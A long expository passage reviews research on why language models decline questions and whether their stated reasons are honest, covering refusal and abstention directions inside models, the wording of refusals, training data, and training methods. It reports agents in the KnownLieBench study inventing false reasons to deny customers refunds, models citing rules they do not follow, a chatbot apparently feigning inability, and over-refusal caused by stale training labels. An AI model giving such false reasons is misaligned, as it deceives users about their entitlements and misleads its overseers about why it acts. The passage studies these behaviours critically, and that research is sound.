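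The usual measure of how similar two directions are is the cosine of the angle between them. For directions a and b, this is a·b / (|a||b|), which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The average cosine between the impossibility and safety directions was 0.087, an angle of about 85 degrees. (It rose to 0.24 when the researchers left in the variation that they had removed in the second step, but most of that overlap came from features that answerable prompts share.)

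Du and Hu conclude that models recognise impossible questions but don't pass this information to the mechanism that makes them refuse. The low cosine between the two directions is weak evidence for that on its own, because one would also hope to find separate directions in a model that could tell "there is no answer" from "I won't say". Asking for an undefined cotangent isn't dangerous, and a model that treated it like a request for a weapon would give the wrong reason for declining.

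In a second comparison, Du and Hu computed another direction for four of the models, using only impossible prompts. They did this by comparing cases where the model pointed out the problem to those where it answered anyway. In the six most reliable comparisons, this direction's average cosine with the impossibility direction was 0.40, an angle of about 66 degrees. The signal that a question is impossible therefore only partly matches the signal that leads a model to object.

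### What happened when researchers changed the activations

A probe can detect information that a model never uses, so Du and Hu tested whether the impossibility direction affects behaviour. They added it to or subtracted it from the activations while the models wrote their replies, and compared the effect with that of a random direction of the same size.

The clearest results came from Mistral-7B. Adding the direction made it object to valid problems that it had previously answered. This happened 33 percentage points more often than with a random direction in maths, and 35 points more often in coding. Subtracting the direction made it answer impossible problems that it had previously objected to, with gains of 38 points in maths and 44 in coding. The effects grew with the strength of the change. On valid coding problems, 2.1% of replies changed at each of the two lowest strengths tested,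 12.5% at the third and 35.4% at the highest.

The other three models were less consistent. Across all four, 10 of the 16 tests on maths and coding reached 30 points, but one model's maths replies didn't respond well in either direction. Stronger doses often produced garbled text. Du and Hu also used AI to help label the replies and didn't check every label by hand. The experiment is still good evidence that the direction can affect whether some models object to impossible problems.

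The effect was weaker for ordinary factual questions whose answer was missing from a passage. Adding the impossibility direction changed replies only 4 to 24 percentage points more often than adding a random direction. Du and Hu therefore limit their conclusion to questions that break formal rules.

Safety training doesn't seem to have created the gap between recognition and refusal. Du and Hu compared six chat models with base models, which have had no post-training, and found a similar angle between the two directions in both. The impossibility signal was already strong in the base models. Developers who want models to act on that signal may have to train them directly to do so.

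### Familiar names and unknown facts

Ordinary ignorance may work differently, because a model has no formal rule for identifying which facts it lacks. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) summarises a 2025 finding by researchers at Anthropic, who found a circuit that makes a language model decline to answer by default. When the model encounters a familiar name, features that represent known people and things suppress this circuit, and the model answers. The Anthropic researchers could make the model decline or invent an answer by changing these features.

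This could explain some confident mistakes, because a model can recognise a name without knowing a particular fact about it. If the bank's assistant has often seen the name of the Hexham branch, the name may switch off the default even though the assistant has never seen the opening year, and it would then invent one. The Anthropic researchers found that the model invents answers when the default is wrongly switched off in this way.

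If a model's "I don't know" depends partly on how familiar a name is, it is less reliable than it sounds. The model may say it only because the name is unfamiliar, even if it could work out the answer from the rest of the question.

### Do different reasons look different inside a model?

A model could give the right reason more easily if its activations distinguished between reasons for declining, and not just between answering and declining. Four studies in 2026 measured whether they do, and their results seem to conflict.

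Itai and colleagues found separate directions for ambiguous questions, questions about things the model can't know, and harmful requests. They worked mainly with a small model, Qwen3-4B, and used pairs of prompts that differed in only one phrase, such as a real book title in one and an invented title in the other. In *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) did the same for missing evidence, unsolvable maths and false premises, and compared the safety direction with what these three directions had in common.

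By contrast, *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that refusals for lack of knowledge and for safety look much alike.

| Study | Directions compared | Cosine | Only prompts that models declined? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Du and Hu | Impossible question and safety | 0.02–0.13 | No |
| Itai and colleagues | Lack of knowledge and safety | 0.19 | No |
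| Itai and colleagues | Ambiguity and safety | 0.09 | No |
| Itai and colleagues | Ambiguity and lack of knowledge | 0.16 | No |
| Lim and colleagues | Missing evidence, unsolvable maths and false premises, in pairs | 0.24–0.57 | No |
| Lim and colleagues | Shared abstention direction and safety | 0.25–0.68 | No |
| Son and colleagues | Lack of knowledge and safety | 0.70–0.79 | Yes |

The last column suggests an explanation. Son and colleagues kept only prompts that all six of their models declined, so their directions capture the decision to decline as well as whatever led to it. Du and Hu used impossible questions whether or not the models objected, and plain refusals were almost absent from the replies. Models may recognise different problems in different ways but use much of the same machinery to decline. (The studies also used different models and layers, and Son and colleagues report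 the layer with the highest cosine, so this explanation is tentative.)

Son and colleagues call their version of this "commit-then-specify". In their models, the shared signal was strong from the early and middle layers onwards. Signals specific to one reason became distinct only in the final layers, where they favoured words such as "presently" for lack of knowledge and "illegal" or "privacy" for safety. If a model commits to declining before it settles on an explanation, it could easily attach the wrong reason to a sound decision. The timing doesn't prove that this happens, though, because the final layers determine which words a model produces, and information about the reason could be present earlier in another form.

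*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that, in a model with 1.7 billion parameters, a direction that predicted "I don't know" replies represented the opening words of such a reply, not what information the model had in general. A probe based on such a direction detects what the model is about to write, so it can't show whether the model's stated reason is true.

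Researchers can also make models give false reasons for not answering by changing their activations. Lim and colleagues asked models who had children with both Julius Caesar and Mark Antony, a trivia question with a well-known answer (Cleopatra). When they added the abstention direction, Qwen 3.5 replied that the question rested on a false premise. When they added the safety direction, Gemma 3 replied that it couldn't answer because the request involved sexually suggestive content. Both models actually failed to answer because the researchers had changed their activations.

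The pattern held across many questions. With the abstention direction, 87% to 96% of valid replies cited reasons such as uncertainty, missing information or a false premise, while 96% to 100% cited safety with the safety direction. The stated reason therefore tends to follow the internal signal, even when the signal has nothing to do with the question. This makes the stated reason useful evidence when the signal is accurate, but when something else has triggered the signal, the model will give a fluent, false explanation.

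### Missing recognition or unused recognition?

For impossible maths and coding questions, most of the evidence suggests that models recognise the flaw but don't act on it. Their activations contain signals of the flaw, and Du and Hu changed models' behaviour by using such signals, as did Liu and colleagues. But recognition is also imperfect. Even with Liu and colleagues' method, the best model failed to abstain on 22% of the flawed problems.

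With ambiguous questions, the problem looks more like a failure to recognize the ambiguity. Models rarely declined to answer ambiguous questions in the robot tests, and often mistook ambiguity for missing information in *RefusalBench*. Itai and colleagues found that activations for ambiguous and clear questions were not well separated in the middle layers of their model, unlike those for harmful and harmless requests. However, their paired questions differed by only a few words, and they cite earlier work that found a strong ambiguity signal in very few neurons, so the signal may exist but be harder to find.

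Both explanations probably apply to false premises. A model may have learned that the bank never charged for replacement cards but fail to use the fact, which better training could fix. If it has never come across the fact, it can't tell that the premise is false, so it needs access to the bank's records instead.

It is less clear how far this applies to the best current models. The studies of activations used open models with at most 70 billion parameters, because outside researchers can't inspect commercial ones. Size alone may not matter much, since Du and Hu found the impossibility signal, nearly at right angles to the safety direction, in models of every size they tested. Differences in training are a bigger worry. Du and Hu caution that their results may not hold for models trained to reason at length. Liu and colleagues did study such models, but only ones with at most 14 billion parameters.

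GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 failed to flag many false premises and missing details, so the problem isn't confined to small models. But their developers have since released stronger models. Recall, the share of these problems a model flags, also can't show whether a model failed to recognise a problem or recognised it and didn't act on it.

Researchers could get some evidence without access to activations by asking a commercial model to answer a flawed question and, in a separate conversation, asking it whether the same question has an answer. If the model identifies the flaw in the second conversation but answers in the first, it can recognise the problem when prompted and doesn't act on that ability by default. They would also have to include sound questions, because a model that calls every question flawed would otherwise pass the test without being able to tell the two kinds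 apart.

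## Do models say "I can't" or "I don't know" when they mean "I won't"?

Even an assistant that has correctly identified its reason for not answering can mislead people by how it words the reply. This is easy to do with "can't", which can mean that the speaker lacks an ability, as in "I can't swim", or that a rule forbids something, as in "I can't park here". If the bank's assistant answers the question about the mother's balance with "I can't help with that", the sentence is true if "can't" means that a rule forbids it to help and false if it means that it is unable to.

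People can usually tell from the request when "I can't" means "I won't". Someone who asks how to build a bomb and hears "I can't help with that" will take it as a refusal. It is harder for the customer who asks about the balance to tell, because a bank's chat assistant might well have no access to accounts. "I can't" misleads when the assistant could have answered, the user can't tell that it could, and the user would act differently if they knew.

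Some other wordings leave less room for a truthful reading, or none:

| Reply | True if the assistant could answer but a rule forbids it? | What the user is likely to conclude |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "I won't discuss that." | Yes | There is a rule or a decision |
| "I can't help with that." | Yes, in one sense | Depends on the request |
| "I'm unable to help with that." | Arguably | The system has a limit |
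| "I have no access to that." | No | Someone else can look it up |
| "I don't know." | No | Someone else may know |

"I can't say" is especially slippery, since people use it both when they don't know something and when they aren't free to tell.

### Grice on opting out

The philosopher H. P. Grice explained in *Logic and Conversation* (1975) how a speaker can mislead without saying anything false. Listeners assume a speaker is cooperating, which means giving as much information as the conversation needs, saying only what they have evidence for, keeping to the point and being clear. When a remark seems to fall short, listeners look for an explanation that fits this assumption. Grice called what a speaker conveys this way an implicature.

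In one of Grice's examples, two people are planning a holiday in France, and one asks where a friend lives. The other replies, "Somewhere in the South of France." The answer is too vague to be useful, so the listener concludes that the speaker doesn't know which town. If the speaker does know, they have pretended not to without saying anything false. The bank's assistant would do much the same if it replied that balances change daily.

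Grice distinguished between quietly violating a rule of conversation, which is liable to mislead, and opting out, which means making it plain that one is unwilling to cooperate in the expected way. His example of opting out is "I cannot say more; my lips are sealed," where the second half makes clear that "cannot" means a prohibition. Opting out stops the listener from inferring ignorance because it gives another explanation for the missing information.

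By this standard, "I can't help with that" only partly opts out, because it makes clear that no answer is coming but not whether the assistant is unwilling or unable. Adding the reason would settle this, as in "I can't help with that, because the bank doesn't let me discuss other people's accounts." Grice also pointed out that speakers can cancel an implicature, and an assistant could do so without revealing what it knows by saying, "I wouldn't tell you that whether or not I had it."

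One objection is that people often say "I can't" out of politeness and deceive nobody. A guest who "can't" come to dinner may not want to. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) draws on older research into excuses to explain the appeal of such phrases. Saying "I can't" spares the other person's feelings because it puts the responsibility on the speaker, while citing a rule puts it on an outside authority and calling the request wrong puts it on the person who asked.

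But the dinner host knows roughly what guests are able to do and can recognize the excuse. Users are more likely to take an assistant's "I can't" literally because they know far less about its abilities, which depend on the tools its developer has connected and may change with the next update.

### Refusals in training data

Models learn how to decline partly from the example replies used in post-training. In *Cannot or Should Not?*, von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues (2024) examined public collections of these examples; the leading developers kept theirs private at the time. They counted any reply in which a model declines or fails to do everything the user asked as a "refusal", so many of their refusals are abstentions.

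Their scheme has 16 categories, but one is for replies that aren't refusals and another is for an exception, in which the model may translate or reorganise text that the user supplies. The other 14 fall into two groups:

- **"Should not" (six categories):** the developer's instructions, the law, hazardous information, intellectual property, privacy, and explicit or offensive content.
- **"Cannot" (eight categories):** a missing capability such as drawing, a missing skill, events after training, facts that nobody knows, facts absent from the training data, missing context, the lack of personal preferences, and an invalid premise.

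The scheme therefore separates "nobody knows", "I don't know", false premises and refusals. It also allows for overlaps, such as when someone asks a text-only model for a graphic image. The model is unable to draw the image and also shouldn't, so "I can't" is true in both senses.

The researchers gathered 8,650 examples. More than half came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The rest came mainly from OpenOrca, Natural Instructions and ShareGPT, with a few from Alpaca and Dolly. GPT-4o proposed a label for each example and one person checked it. Four people then independently labelled 501 examples without seeing the earlier labels.

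The four annotators often disagreed. They all chose the same single category for only 27% of the examples, and for 10% they used at least four different categories between them. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, ranged from 0.42 to 0.59 for pairs of annotators, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Alpha is 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance), so if people disagreed on 40% of cases when chance alone would produce 80%, it would be 0.5.

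Some of this disagreement arose because the researchers had deliberately picked varied and unusual examples. But they also blame replies that gave no reason, so the annotators had to guess it from the request. The examples in their category definitions show how hard that is. "I can't help with that", with or without "sorry", illustrates five of the six "should not" categories, in reply to requests for things as different as song lyrics, shoplifting tips and a dangerous virus. The "cannot" examples use the same verb, as in "I cannot draw pictures".

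The task was hard for AI models too. The best of those tested, Mistral Large, chose the annotators' most common label 52% of the time, compared with about 6% expected by chance. An auditor who used such a model to sort refusals into these categories would still get many of them wrong.

Von Recum and colleagues did not train a chatbot on these examples to see how it would explain its refusals, so they can't say what the data taught any model. Still, it seems likely that a model trained to respond to a legal worry, a developer's rule and a dangerous topic with the same sentence would learn to decline without learning to say why. OpenAI's early guidance, which asked models to state their "inability" when they refused, would have encouraged the same habit. All of this evidence is about models from 2024 and earlier.

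### How newer models decline harmful requests

By 2026, most models gave reasons, at least when they declined harmful requests. Li and colleagues sent 200 harmful prompts to 16 models from six families, including GPT-5.3, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.20. The prompts covered 14 types of harm, from violent crime to risky specialist advice. GPT-5.5 labelled the 3,200 replies. Its label for the stated reason matched the human label in 72 of the 77 cases checked.

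The models declined in 77% of their replies. The table shows the main reason they gave, with examples from the researchers' coding guide.

| Stated reason | Share of refusals | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The request is harmful, wrong or illegal | 70% | "I can't help with content that humiliates or degrades someone." |
| None | 23% | "I can't help with that." |
| The model's own rules | 6% | "My guidelines won't allow me to discuss that." |
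| Lack of ability or information | 1% | "I do not have sufficient information to answer this question." |

Li and colleagues also recorded how the models worded their refusals. They classed 90% as explicit, and no model hedged with phrases such as "I don't think I can". The models gave an explanation before declining in only 3% of refusals. Among OpenAI and Anthropic models, apologies fell from more than 90% of refusals in those released in early 2024 to 4% or less in those released in early 2026.

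"Explicit" here means the reply directly rejects the requested action, so "I can't help with that" and "I won't write that" both count. The 90% figure shows that models make it clear whether they are declining, but not why. The researchers didn't report how often models said "can't" and how often they said "won't".

The 1% in the bottom row is more informative. It shows that models rarely claim to be unable to comply when they decline harmful requests. They did so in about 25 of roughly 2,460 replies, and some of those claims may have been true. The actual share could be slightly higher, because when a reply gave several reasons, the coders recorded only the one closest to the words of refusal.

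Most of the unexplained refusals came from a few older models. GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its refusals, Llama 3.1 8B in 77% and Llama 3.1 70B in 68%. Claude Opus 4.6 gave an ethical reason in 92% of its refusals. An ethical reason makes it clear that "can't" means "won't", since nobody who reads "I can't help with content that humiliates someone" suspects a technical fault. But it can also sound like scolding. Li and colleagues found that models criticised the request in about 40% of refusals concerning suicide and self-harm, where criticism could make a distressed person feel worse.

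These results come from plainly harmful requests, where "can't" is least likely to mislead because people can guess why the model declined. The researchers didn't test requests like a customer asking a bank's assistant about a rival's mortgage, where the customer may not know there is a rule against answering. They also coded only the reasons the models gave, which may not have been the true ones. In the Oversight Board's tests, for example, Claude Sonnet 4 cited a rule about all political figures that it didn't follow.

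### Customer-service agents that know better

Researchers have to establish what a model knows before they can show that it knowingly gave a false reason. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) does this with a benchmark called KnownLieBench, in which AI agents handle customers' requests for companies that would rather not grant them. The 112 cases cover eight areas, including refunds, insurance claims and subscription cancellations. The law or the retailer's own policy entitles the customer to what they want in 64 cases, and refusing is correct in the other 48.

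Each test has three steps:

1. The researchers give the model the policy, the customer's record and the customer's message. They tell it that no customer is present and nothing is at stake, and ask what the customer is entitled to.
2. If it answers correctly, the same model talks to a simulated customer, played by another AI model. It has the policy and the record in front of it, and it can grant the request or turn it down.
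3. A third model, GPT-5.1, reads the conversation and looks for false claims. A claim counts only if the judge can quote the agent's exact words.

Models passed the first step in 89% to 100% of the cases where the company owed the customer something, and the researchers scored only the cases where the model passed. Ignorance of the customer's rights is therefore unlikely to explain what the models did next.

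The researchers ran every case under three sets of private instructions. The first told the agent to follow the policy accurately. The second gave it an incentive. In the refund cases, the company was under pressure to cut cash refunds, each one would count against the agent's record, and the agent should avoid paying "by any means available to you in the conversation". The third told the agent to deny the remedy and make up a plausible reason. The table shows, for seven of the 18 models, the share of scored conversations that contained a false claim, averaged over customers who began with low, medium or high trust in the agent.

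| Model | Told to follow policy | Given an incentive | Told to deny the remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 1% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2% | 2% | 37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1% | 13% | 87% |
| Grok 4.3 | 0% | 24% | 84% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1% | 38% | 86% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2% | 53% | 86% |

On average, the 18 models made false claims about 25% of the time with an incentive alone and 69% of the time with an instruction to deceive. With the incentive alone, Gemini 3.5 Flash made false claims three times as often as the older Gemini 2.5 Flash, so newer models were not always more honest.

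In one conversation, a customer asked Llama 3.1 8B to refund a charging station that had arrived without its power adapter. The model wrote in its private reasoning, "I need to issue a refund without giving in to their request." It then told the customer that company policy provided for store credit when someone was closing an account, but no such policy existed. In another conversation, DeepSeek-V3.2, which had instructions to deceive, told a customer whose $520 sofa had never arrived that the bank "can't initiate a dispute". This was false, because the bank was able to open a dispute and its policy entitled the customer to one.

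The percentages include any invented fees, deadlines or procedures, which the knowledge check didn't cover, as well as false claims that a remedy was unavailable. For 15 of the models, the researchers also counted only the false claims in conversations where the agent never told the customer that the remedy was available, which lowered the rate under the incentive from 21.9% to 14.7%. That is the closest available estimate of how often agents called a remedy unavailable, though in some of those conversations the agent may have invented a fee without mentioning the remedy, rather than denying that it was available. When people checked a sample, they rejected about 9% of the claims the judge had marked as lies.

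More importantly, the agents may not have been acting on the incentive alone. The phrase "by any means available" comes close to permission to lie, and a milder note might have produced fewer false claims. The agents were also told not to reveal the incentive, so they couldn't give their true reason for withholding a refund. But they could have obeyed without lying. If they had kept recommending store credit and never mentioned the refund, that would not have counted as a false claim. Under the same instructions, GPT-5.5 made no false claims in the scored cases, where the company owed the customer something.

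The simulated customers' trust in the agent barely affected how often it lied, but customers who trusted it more caught fewer of the lies. Among the 11 models that lied most under the incentive, customers who began with low trust caught 72% of the lies, and those who began with high trust caught 32%. Real customers might behave differently, but if they don't, the people most inclined to believe a stated reason are also the least likely to discover that it is false.

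### One long conversation with "Model-Z"

*State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models* (Lee, 2025) describes a less clear-cut case, from an 86-turn conversation in Korean between Lee and a commercial chatbot, which Lee calls Model-Z. The model readily analysed other companies and markets, but when Lee asked it to judge its own developer, it replied that it had no access to internal documents or no basis for a judgement. When Lee pointed out the contrast, the model agreed that it was "an obvious inconsistency" from the outside.

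Lee calls this pattern "learned incapacity", by analogy with learned helplessness, in which people or animals that have had no control over unpleasant events stop trying to control them, even when they could. On this view, training has made the model treat certain topics as risky, and the model describes its resulting reluctance as an inability.

The paper considers three other explanations:

- **A keyword filter.** The company's name might have triggered the refusals. Lee replies that indirect questions met the same response and that a simple filter wouldn't produce long explanations.
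- **A real lack of information.** The model may have had no evidence about its maker's internal affairs. Lee replies that it analysed other companies without asking for their internal documents.
- **Caution about legal liability.** The developer may have trained the model to avoid risky statements about itself. Lee accepts that this fits much of the evidence and regards learned incapacity as a description of how such caution shows up in conversation.

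Lee gives too little weight to the possibility that the model lacked information, because the questions weren't comparable. The model's best analysis of an outside subject was about the prospects for AI recruitment start-ups in Korea, which anyone can assess from public facts. One of the disputed questions about its maker was whether the company had trained it to push customers towards a paid service. Only insiders could settle that, so "I have no basis for a judgement" may have been true. A fairer test would be to ask the model the same question about a rival company's chatbot.

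The model's admissions don't settle the matter either, because chatbots often give way to insistent users, and Lee deliberately kept pressing the model by pointing out contradictions and demanding explanations. Late in the conversation, Lee asked what role a fictional "Model-Z" with the same behaviour would have, and the model described itself as a tool for gaslighting humanity. That description is better evidence of how the conversation had influenced the model than of why it had declined anything.

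Lee also fits a formula to the conversation. It gives the model's tendency to refuse as 1/(1 + e^(−βG)), where G = A − C. A is the pressure from training to avoid a topic, C is the model's competence at the task, and β sets how sharply the tendency responds to G. The tendency is 50% when A and C are equal and rises as A grows. Lee did not measure A or C but took the values of G from the labels Lee had given each turn, so the curve restates those labels. Lee presents it as a description, not as an account of what happens inside the model.

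Lee chose the material because it showed the pattern, so the study can't show how common the pattern is. It also can't show whether other models behave the same way, what in the training caused the refusals or, most importantly here, whether the stated reason was false. Lee presents the study as a way to generate hypotheses and recommends repeating it with standard prompts, more users and more models.

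### How often each kind of misstatement occurs

A model's reason for not answering can mislead because the wording is ambiguous, because the model is mistaken, or because it states a falsehood that it has the information to avoid. The evidence is much better for some of these than for others.

| Kind of misstatement | Example | Best available figure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ambiguous wording | "I can't help with that", when a rule forbids it | 23% of refusals of harmful requests gave no reason |
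| Wrong reason given in error | "The passage lacks that information", when the question is ambiguous | GPT-4o chose the wrong reason about 46% of the time on *RefusalBench* |
| False reason despite knowledge | "Our system can't refund your card", when it can | False claims in 0% to 53% of conversations under an incentive, depending on the model |

Ambiguous wording is probably the most common of the three, but the 23% doesn't measure how often it misleads anyone. Some of those refusals may have used "won't", and most of the users would have guessed the reason anyway. None of these studies gives a figure for ordinary requests, where "can't" could do more damage.

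There is good evidence that models often give wrong reasons by mistake, but *RefusalBench* left out refusals, so it doesn't cover a model that mistakes its own refusal for an inability. Lee's Model-Z might have made that mistake, given a true reason, or knowingly given a false one. We can't tell which without checking what the model knew.

False reasons are most serious when the model knows they are false, and KnownLieBench provides the strongest evidence that this happens. It is not a general habit, since no model made false claims in more than about 2% of conversations when instructed to follow the policy. But when a company's interests conflict with a customer's, some models readily give false reasons, while others almost never do. A company that deploys an agent therefore has a good deal of influence over how truthful the agent's reasons are, through the model it picks and the instructions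 it writes.

There is the least evidence that models say "I don't know" when they mean "I won't". Lee's conversation raises the possibility but doesn't establish it, and the other studies mostly concern "I can't" and invented rules. Some Chinese models give false answers on censored subjects, but that is different from pretending not to know. The method behind KnownLieBench would suit this question well. Researchers could ask a model for facts under neutral conditions, keep only those it gets right, give it a reason to withhold them, and count how often it then says "I don't know".

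## How can a model be trained to give the right reason?

Post-training can teach a model to give reasons the same way it teaches everything else, with example replies and rewards. Both require someone to decide which reason is right for each question in the training data. For all four reasons except "I don't know," they can do this without knowing anything about the model.

| Reason | What settles the label | What can make it wrong later |
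| --- | --- | --- |
| "Nobody knows" | The state of human knowledge | Somebody finds the answer |
| False premise | The facts about the subject | The facts change |
| "I won't say" | The developer's policy | The policy changes |
| "I don't know" | The model's own performance | Training changes the model |

A developer could write "The bank has never charged for replacement cards" once and train any model on it. But they would have to test each model before writing the right reply to the question about the Hexham branch. Yang, Chern and colleagues make the same point in *Alignment for Honesty* (2023). They say that people decide what counts as harmful, but what counts as unknown usually depends on the model.

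Wrong labels do harm whether they overstate or understate what the model knows. Training a model to give a year it doesn't know teaches it to make up years, and training it to say "I don't know" when it does know teaches it to feign ignorance.

### Asking the model ten times

Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, tested what a model knew by having it answer each training question once and comparing its answer with the correct one. They then trained it on the correct answers, adding "I am sure" where it had been right and "I am unsure" where it had been wrong.

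Asking a question once is a noisy test, since a model that guesses right 30% of the time will pass it 30% of the time. Zhang and colleagues also tried asking each question ten times and measuring how much the answers varied. They used entropy, −Σ p ln p, where p is the share of the ten attempts that gave a particular answer. Ten identical answers score 0, an even split between two answers scores 0.69, and ten different answers score 2.30. They assigned "I am unsure" to the half of the questions with the highest scores. This method can sort the questions without an answer key, but it treats the model as sure of an answer even when the model gives the same wrong one ten times.

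Yang and colleagues combined ten attempts with an answer key. In their example, a model asked to name a dwarf who is a chief character in *The Lord of the Rings* gets it right (Gimli) three times out of ten, so its "expected accuracy" is 0.3. In the simplest version of their method, every question below a chosen threshold gets "I don't know" as its target reply. Another version puts all ten attempts into the training data, so the model sees "Gimli" three times and "I don't know" seven times. That version came out best on the honesty score in *Alignment for Honesty*, which rewards declining questions the model can't answer and penalises declining ones it used to get right. (Researchers still use the method. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) takes the share of correct attempts as the confidence that a model ought to report.)

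Neither method teaches a model to distinguish between reasons for not answering. Yang and colleagues trained their models to give the standard reply "I apologize, but I'm not able to provide an answer to the question," which could equally be a refusal. Their automatic check also treats phrases such as "I'm not able to" as signs of not knowing, so it could count a refusal as an admission of ignorance.

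Zhang and colleagues trained models only to say when they were unsure, then tested them on three sets of questions that nobody should answer, many of which contradict common sense or involve made-up concepts. The models declined 87% to 99% of these questions, while models with ordinary fine-tuning declined at most 35%. Zhang and colleagues see this as evidence that declining is a general skill, and declining is better than inventing an answer. But "I am unsure" is the wrong reason to give when the premise is plainly false, so the habit of declining generalised without the ability to say why.

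### Labels that expire

These labels describe the model before training, but training changes the model. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) measured this change by fine-tuning Llama 3 8B only on questions that it already answered correctly and confidently, then retesting it. The model's score rose on 69% of the questions where it had scored below 0.5. Not all of those questions will have gone from unknown to known, but presumably some did, making their "I don't know" labels false.

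Training on expired labels makes a model too cautious. Zhu and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which this kind of training cut accuracy from 45% to 29% on one set of trivia questions and from 25% to 16% on another. They also attribute part of the problem to very similar questions getting opposite labels. To deal with expired labels, they first do a trial run of the training and throw out the "I don't know" examples on which the model improved.

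Labels can also fail the other way, when later training undoes an honest "I don't know". *SEAT* (2025) reports that Llama 3 8B usually abstained on questions about invented facts, but answered them confidently after conventional fine-tuning on new material. This is a risk for a bank that buys a well-behaved model and fine-tunes it on its own documents. *SEAT* reduces the effect by freezing most of the model's parameters during fine-tuning.

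A more direct remedy is to keep measuring what the model knows during training. *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does this with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several replies to each question and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. If at least one reply is correct, the question counts as known, and a correct answer earns +1 while a wrong answer or an "I don't know" earns −1. If none is correct, "I don't know" earns +1 and a wrong answer −1. The model writes a new group of replies each time, so whether a question counts as known is updated as the model changes.

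Requiring at least one correct reply is a low bar, though. Suppose a model writes eight replies to a question that it gets right 10% of the time. The chance of at least one correct reply is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%. So more often than not, training would punish the model for saying "I don't know" to a question that it gets wrong nine times out of ten. A higher bar, such as requiring half the replies to be correct, would avoid this. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) instead builds its training examples from the model's internal beliefs, to reduce both excessive abstention and invented answers.

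### Breaking good questions on purpose

The other reasons are easier to label, and researchers can create examples of some of them. In *Don't Just Say "I don't know"!*, Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2024) had a model rewrite ordinary questions so that they could no longer be answered. People wrote only 20 examples, five for each of four types: incomplete questions, questions about the future, questions that rest on a mistake, and ambiguous questions. The model followed these examples to rewrite thousands of questions. For instance, one question that rests on a mistake asks which animal is on top of the men's Wimbledon trophy, which has a fruit on top.

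Deng and colleagues next told the model what was wrong with each question and asked it to point this out in a reply. Explaining a known flaw is much easier than finding one, so a model can write training examples better than its usual replies. The model also compared each spoiled question and its reply with the original pair and discarded pairs that had barely changed, since their questions might still have answers. The researchers fine-tuned the model on the rest and repeated the process for three rounds.

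F1 measures how well a model names the type of flaw, combining how many questions of each type it finds with how often its labels are right (1 is perfect). Training raised the F1 of one small model, Vicuna 7B, from 0.08 and 0.13 on two test sets to 0.44 and 0.45, and raised Llama 2 7B's from 0.31 to 0.40 on both. Even after training, the models found only about half of the questions of each type. Explanations of ambiguity were the weakest. Human raters gave Vicuna's replies an average helpfulness score of 0.40 on ambiguous questions and 1.95 on questions about the future.

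The method can't produce examples of ordinary ignorance, because rewriting a question doesn't reveal whether a particular model knows the answer.

### A separate marker for each reason

In *Refusal Tokens*, Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B to begin each reply with one of six markers, one for an ordinary answer and one for each of the five CoCoNot categories of non-answer. The model therefore chooses a reason for declining before it writes the rest of the reply. Because the model assigns a probability to each marker, a developer can set how high that probability must be before the model declines, separately for each category and without retraining.

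This worked fairly well. When the researchers lowered the threshold to 0.1 for two kinds of request, non-answers rose from 85% to 90% for humanizing requests and from 86% to 94% for indeterminate ones. The model still declined only about 12% of the harmless questions that resembled harmful ones, compared with 23% at the same threshold when a single marker covered all non-answers.

An overseer could log the markers, which would be much easier than working out a reason from the wording of each reply. But a marker is only a prediction about the type of request, and it can give the wrong reason for not answering. Many of the humanizing requests asked for stock or financial recommendations, and the model often chose another category's marker. Jain and colleagues point out that such a request could also fall under missing real-time data or safety. Several reasons may be true at once, but the model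 can give only one marker.

The adjustable bar for declining can make the model's stated reason false. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 80% to answering and 15% to the "indeterminate" marker. With the bar at 10%, it declines and explains that the question has no single answer. But it would have answered if the developer hadn't set the bar so low, so the setting is part of the true reason.

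Adjusting the bar also makes more sense for some reasons than others. If a developer makes a model less inclined to say "I won't", it can give the answer it was holding back, but a question with a false premise has no correct answer. Jain and colleagues illustrate this with a question about when George Orwell wrote *The Invisible Man*. With a low bar, the model replies that H. G. Wells wrote it, while with a high bar it replies that Orwell wrote it in 1952.

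They also found that teaching a model one reason for not answering can make it decline questions where that reason doesn't apply. After training only on non-answers to questions with unclear dates or about recent events, the model declined about 15% of ordinary trivia questions, up from almost none. Adding an equal number of similar questions that it could answer prevented this. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) traces abstention to individual training examples and compares the effects of deleting them, giving them more weight or rewriting them.

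### The price of rewarding reasons

Reinforcement learning needs only a score for each reply, not an example to copy. That makes it flexible, but the score for abstaining also determines how often a model abstains. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) explicitly treats that score as a way to adjust the abstention rate.

Suppose a correct answer earns +1, a wrong one −3 and abstaining 0. If the model has probability p of being right, answering earns p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3 on average, which is better than abstaining only when p is above 75%.

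Now suppose the developer adds a bonus of 0.3 for abstaining with the right reason. Answering is then better only if 4p − 3 > 0.3, which means p must be above 82.5%. A model that is 80% sure when the Hexham branch opened would score 0.2 on average by answering and 0.3 by truthfully saying that it isn't sure enough. Over ten such questions, users would avoid two wrong answers but lose eight correct ones.

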